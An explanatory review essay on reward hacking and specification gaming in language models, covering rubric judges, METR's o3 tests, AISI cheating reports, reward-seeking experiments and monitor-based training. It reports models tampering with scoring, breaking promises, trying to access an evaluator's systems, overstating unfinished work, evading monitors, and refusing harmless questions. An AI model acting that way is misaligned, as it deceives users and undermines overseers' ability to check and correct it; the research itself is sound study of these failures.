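AI companies now publish *model specifications*, documents that set out how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1 per cent of them non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's own o3 35.5 per cent. The judges' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights. In one case, the judges differed over whether deliberately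 giving only part of the relevant information breaks a rule about being factual.

The study looked for hard cases, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests. But in hard cases, two developers who trained on the same document with different judges would give their optimisers different objectives. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that human annotators and training algorithms also have to settle conflicts that a specification leaves open. Checking the finished model doesn't avoid the problem, because audits such as *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' specifications, also use a language model as the judge.

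One response is to write down how the judge interprets the criteria in enough detail for people to inspect it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments. Three smaller models each scored candidate answers on every one of the 89 behaviours and ranked the answers under the constitution's guidance. The researchers then found the weights on the behaviours that best reproduced the rankings.

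For one of the three models, Google's Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The model's rankings favoured answers that shifted towards the user's opinion. The researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been hidden among millions of numbers. After training with the penalty, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text they had not trained on.

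A constitution can tell a model to be helpful and to avoid harm, but it is hard to say in words exactly how much of one to give up for the other. The weights on the criteria set that trade-off. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became both more helpful and more harmful. A person or a model still has to choose the weights, even when the objective starts out in ordinary language.

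Reward models can contain objectives that nobody wrote down. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) looks for them by comparing versions of a model saved at different points in training. A language model proposes sentences describing how the answers changed, such as "Increase response length and verbosity". The method keeps the sentence that best explains the rewards not yet accounted for, then repeats the search. Models trained on the resulting list earned over 90 per cent as much of the original reward as models trained directly on that reward.

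They applied this to an openly available reward model meant to promote helpfulness. In one run, the largest weights went to specific, clear advice and to length, but a smaller one went to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Across 34 runs, the method found an undesirable objective like this 58.8 per cent of the time, so a single run could easily miss it. The descriptions can also be hard to use. When people saw sample answers and had to pick the matching objective from four, they were right 39.9 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

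### Points without improvement

A judge can misread a clear criterion, or apply it correctly while the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the answers but was not used in training.

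Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of the medical criteria. During training, the researchers looked at criteria for which an answer had newly gained credit. On the medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39 per cent of these credits at the first check and 65 per cent by the end. On the science questions, the share rose from 63 to 75 per cent. The reward from the judge kept rising while the reward from the panel levelled off.

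The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted statements that only shared a criterion's general topic. In the burn example, "cool the burn" might earn the point for specifying 20 minutes under running water.

The panel consists of language models, which might share blind spots. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose rules exist as code, so a program can score every output exactly. It trains a small model against deliberately flawed checkers. Training against a checker that was too lenient lowered the model's true reward in every repeat, though the drop was not always statistically significant.

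Training with a judge that applied the rubric well did not ensure better answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

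One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Answer C's advice about blisters is a small example of this. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics, so it remains a plausible explanation of a correlation.

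A model can also learn to fool judges that had no role in its training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train other models. Judges that gave a score immediately were easy to exploit, even with rubrics. Models trained by judges that reasoned first scored very highly with GPT-OSS-120B, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above several leading models.

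Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model in training learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the favoured feature was already common in good answers, presumably because ordinary training was encouraging that feature anyway. On HealthBench, training with the unbiased judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 per cent, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1 per cent.

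### Larger models and more checks

Images add another difficulty, because a judge may reward a description without checking it against the picture. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then estimated what share of the answers were reward hacking:

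| What the reward checked | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also keywords about the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The first reward strongly favoured refusing, and the models learned to refuse harmless questions. Larger models and the reference answers both helped, but even the best combination left 26.4 per cent of answers worse than before reinforcement learning. The image check did harm at every model size, because a model could satisfy it by naming likely objects without using the image properly.

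When a vision-language model did the checking instead, on questions about charts, reward hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only if the check is reliable. They are probably right, but this comparison is weak support. The chart questions were a different task, and the model that checked answers during training also graded them afterwards, so some of the small improvement may come from learning what the checking model accepts.

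### Stronger judges, earlier stopping and revised criteria

Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one helps. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15 and 28 per cent with the stronger judge and did not rise during training. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. But the stronger judge still made the same three kinds of mistake, though less often, and it could not penalise faults that the rubric did not cover. Weak judges are also cheaper, which matters because the judge has to score every answer.

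Another option is to stop training before the judge's errors take over. The training reward doesn't show when, since it was still at or near its highest when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no other judge. They show the model in training the rubric and have it write answers, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

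gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write as though it had the rubric in front of it. In all four runs, it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, the peak came midway through training, so a developer could have stopped there. But the test measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, and absorbing a bad rubric well doesn't help. With the stronger judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until training ended, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

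Developers can also limit how far a model searches for high scores. Gaebler and colleagues trained their models on the best answers from a fixed set of candidates, which leaves less room to discover tricks than reinforcement learning does. They don't know whether their results would hold under stronger optimisation. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour when they kept the judge from being too confident by limiting its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent when it reasoned before choosing. Liu and colleagues found that the usual penalty on KL divergence did not improve results, so whether a limit helps may depend on what kind it is.

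Revising the criteria works best when someone has already seen the failure. Bai and colleagues reworded their principles to discourage overreactions, and the answers seemed to improve. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with more and more complex code that confused the judge, and one more style check stopped it. The burn rubric can be fixed just as easily. Adding a fifth criterion, "avoids telling the reader to burst blisters", with a weight of 0.9 lowers answer C from 1.00 to 0.76 and raises answer A from 0.90 to 0.92. But the next high-scoring answer might recommend putting toothpaste on the burn, and nobody would know until someone read it.

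## Systems that know the intended objective and pursue another

Even if the burn rubric were completely fixed and a judge applied it without error, the trained system might still pursue something else. Premise 6 rules this out. The CoastRunners boat does little to test this premise, because it had no concept of a race and could not have known that it was doing the wrong thing. Language models, however, can describe what their users want, so researchers can check whether the models act on it.

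### METR's tests of o3

The best-known evidence comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It describes programming and AI research tasks on which several models raised their scores by tampering with the scoring or finding the answers used to check their work. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, and its entry looked up an answer the scoring system had already calculated. When METR asked o3 ten times whether a plan of this kind adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time.

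How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem it cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may also have led it to consider cheating. The RE-Bench problems may also have been harder.

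METR then changed the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

METR cautions that the scientific scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this. A model might also treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and on some tasks o3 consistently judged that its cheating was what the user wanted. The rates are uncertain because METR's two ways of finding cheats each missed cases that the other caught. Still, people who attempted the same tasks had a financial reason to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way,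 although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few used.

Answering "no" to a direct question also doesn't prove that o3 had considered the user's intention while writing the program. Later evidence shows that models sometimes do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. In many other cases, though, the reasoning didn't mention cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they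 described it as wrong less than half the time, so o3's ten clear answers are not typical.

### How the habit grows despite the knowledge

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation from population genetics, which normally tracks how a useful gene spreads. If p is the share of answers that show some behaviour, its log-odds are L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and they change at the rate

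dL/dt = κη × g

where t counts batches of training and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The number g is the behaviour's advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives.

If a model starts by cheating in one answer in 1,000, L starts at about −6.9. If κη × g stays at 0.05, L reaches 0 after about 140 batches, when half of the answers are cheats. After about 280 batches, nearly all of them are.

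The equation has no term for whether the model knows that the behaviour is unwanted. That knowledge can help only indirectly, in two ways. If earlier training has made the model reluctant to cheat, cheating starts from a lower share. But starting at one in a million instead of one in 1,000 only doubles the time cheating takes to become common, unless it is so rare that it never occurs during training. A grader can also recognise the cheat and mark it down, which lowers g.

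Real training is messier, but the equation predicts it fairly well. Its developers fitted the constant to a single run, and the equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. They could also predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements taken before reinforcement learning began.

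Comparisons of models before and after this kind of training support the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests of four pairs of open models in eight settings. In one setting, a model had to answer questions stored in files, but one file was empty, and the prompt said that the checker would look only at the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested separately, read the checking code and invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

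In all four pairs, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited such flaws more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits the large share of coding in the models' training. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, since the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress on a task to have a chance to cheat.

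A model's stated preferences can also have little effect on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and found that each model ranked them consistently. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, the funded outcome stayed the same and only one of each pair of prompts urged the model to try hard. Judges preferred the work written with that instruction 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work when urged to.

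### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model that cheats might have learned a collection of separate tricks, or it might have learned to work out what will score well and do that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the second *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. The boat had no concept of a reward, so it was reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A model that leaves a set of tests alone because a grader would probably notice tampering is reward-seeking, even though it isn't hacking anything. This model behaves as intended, but its reason for doing so disappears when nobody is grading.

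Reward-seeking is hard to detect, since a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
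2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two roles swapped. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

Teaching a model only about the grader would not have worked, because the model might have inferred that users shared the grader's preference and acted to please them. Stating that preference in the prompt would have looked like a test.

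They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete the work. It broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
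|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column gives the measure that Højmark and colleagues use for most of their tests. For the late version, this is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91).

The late version broke its promise in 87 per cent of cases, close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from doing so, even though it had read in the same documents that the leadership preferred a finished task. Honest behaviour of this sort is no evidence that a model has adopted its developers' aims.

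The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, the leadership and a fictional European law. Results changed comparatively little when those other three were set against each other, so o3 had not simply become more suggestible. A separate experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that taught it to hack tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the hacking version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

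The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from only one run, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. This is counter-evidence, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method needs a lot of tuning, so a null result on a new model could reflect poor documents. Olmo 3 also showed the smallest rise in cheating of the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. Its training may have done less than o3's to encourage learning about graders.

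### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies differences in training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis.

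Suppose a model starts out using a trick that works on one kind of task in one answer in 100, and reasoning about what the grader will reward in one answer in 10,000. Each batch in which either habit is rewarded adds 0.05 to that habit's log-odds. Over 400 batches of a single kind of task, both habits grow at the same rate, so the trick remains 100 times as common as the reasoning and ends up in nearly every answer.

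If the same 400 batches are divided among 20 kinds of task, each with a different trick, each trick gets only 20 batches of practice, which raises its share from 1 per cent to less than 3 per cent. Reasoning about the grader gets practice in all 400 batches and becomes dominant, although it started out much rarer.

Doing what the person asked is also a general strategy, and variety in training environments should favour it for the same reason. It scores lower than reward-seeking only where a grader rewards something other than what the person intended, so the number of faulty graders matters as well as the number of environments. But even perfect graders might not remove reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker would score as well as a model that shared its developers' aims.

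### Cheating at chess, or misreading the rules

Some apparent cheating may be a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, argues this by repeating a chess experiment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model was told that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a leading chess program, and that only a win would score. Astra got its moves from a chess engine on the same machine in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

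Developers train models like Astra to use tools, so it could plausibly have counted the engine as part of its ability. When Hoang defined ability as what one can work out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 games and lost all five. In another version, which replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", it used the engine in 1 of 10 games.

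Chance does not plausibly explain the difference. If the definition had no effect, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five games in which the model did not use the engine were exactly the five with the definition. But five games are too few to estimate precisely how often the model uses the engine with the definition, because a model that used it in 45 per cent of games would still have a 5 per cent chance of never using it in five.

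Since only a win scored, the losses mean that Astra gave up almost any chance of scoring once the instructions were clear. Either it followed the stated rule even though this hurt its score, or it expected someone to check for the engine. If it was following the rule, the original 20 games were mainly a failure to work out what the person meant, which belongs to premise 3. Astra's silence about the engine fits that explanation less well, but it might have seen no reason to mention an engine it thought was allowed.

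Ambiguity can't explain o3's behaviour in the same way, because o3 described its own plan as contrary to the user's intention and kept planning to cheat after being told not to. Explaining the behaviour of a model like Astra by ambiguity also doesn't make the model safe to rely on. Hoang tried 41 wordings and retested the five most promising, and one of those still led to engine use in 3 of 10 games. The commenter Brendan Long replied that a genie that needs such precise wishes is dangerous, because people have to know before asking whether it will do what they intend.

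### How often current models cheat

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios, and these are the results for five of them:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

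The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the models' understanding of the rules seems very unlikely to differ by anywhere near that much. Google made both the third model and the last, so a developer's general approach doesn't determine the rate by itself either. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, but saw no clear trend with capability. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect. Models can therefore become more capable without cheating frequently.

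Cheating rates can also change quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model. By December, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. The comparison is rough because the two organisations used different tests. Cawley (2026) likewise reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

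A low cheating rate is good for users whatever the reason for it, but it is weaker evidence for premise 6, because a model may refrain from cheating either to follow the user's wishes or because it expects to be caught. Højmark and colleagues give one example in which a model sides with users because it thinks graders will reward that, and another in which GPT-5.5 treats the conflict as a test. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent a run, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 independent runs is about 55 per cent, though ordinary work may offer fewer incentives to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

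### Work that only looks finished

Tests count rule violations, but a model can also fail its user without breaking a rule. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, argues that this happens often in everyday use on difficult tasks. Its author worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which would skip the harder parts of a large task, stop early and present a long list of achievements that implied the work was complete. When asked directly whether it had followed the full instructions, the model would typically say at once that it hadn't.

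As with o3's ten answers, the model could report the shortfall as soon as someone asked, but had not acted on it or mentioned it. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped in straightforward cases. In harder cases, the first copy's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the task was done, occasionally even when the author had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.

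The essay calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking*. Its author doubts that the models have a coherent plan to deceive, and suspects a mixture of habits that did well in training, where graders could not properly check the harder tasks. If so, this is the same weak-judge failure seen in rubric training, now appearing in ordinary use. Training rewarded answers that looked complete, so the model keeps producing them even though users want the work done.

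These are one person's impressions, although they draw partly on what other users told the author. The author also pushes models to their limits, often running them unsupervised for long periods, and accepts that some failures may reflect a lack of ability. A model that runs out of room to work may stop because it can't continue effectively, but that would not explain why it describes the result as finished.

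### Using the knowledge to train out the habit

A model that can recognise cheating can in principle help to remove it. Developers could have it check another model's work for cheating and lower the reward whenever it finds any. METR considers this strategy and gives reasons to doubt that it will be enough.

The main problem with penalising the cheats a monitor catches is that training still rewards those it misses. Suppose an answer scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails or the monitor catches it cheating, and that honest work passes 40 per cent of the time, for an average score of 0.4. A crude cheat that the monitor catches nine times in ten averages only 0.1, so training suppresses it. A subtler cheat that the monitor catches three times in ten averages 0.7, so training reinforces it. If the task is so hard that honest work passes only 5 per cent of the time, training reinforces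 even the crude cheat, because its average of 0.1 beats the 0.05 for honest work.

Some evidence supports this worry. METR cites work by OpenAI in which training models not to exploit a task sometimes led them to cheat in ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. The sums also imply that cheating should be most persistent where honest work has no chance of succeeding. This fits AISI's most extreme case, in which a faulty set-up had made a task impossible and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

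METR suggests instead using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring so that developers can fix it. The cheat then no longer raises the score, even if the monitor would miss it next time. Someone still has to recognise the cheat at least once, and METR expects that to get harder as models become more capable. On some tasks, telling a clever shortcut from a cheat already takes expert knowledge.

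Results since 2025 are better than these doubts might suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to reduce and could measure their progress.

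Training on good conduct in general might address failures nobody has listed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved models' behaviour on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

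Developers can therefore use knowledge of the intention to train out much of the cheating that people or models can recognise, and the lowest rates on Gray Swan's list suggest that they have already done much of this. Five months before that list appeared, AISI thought that removing the behaviour robustly "may not be easy". Redwood's author gave a 70 per cent chance that the problems in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely that similar ones would persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. On such work the grader may not know what a good result is, and a model that has learned to satisfy graders has the least incentive to produce one. Repeating the test of opposed beliefs on the models that now cheat least would help to show whether they have stopped cheating in general or only when it isn't rewarded.
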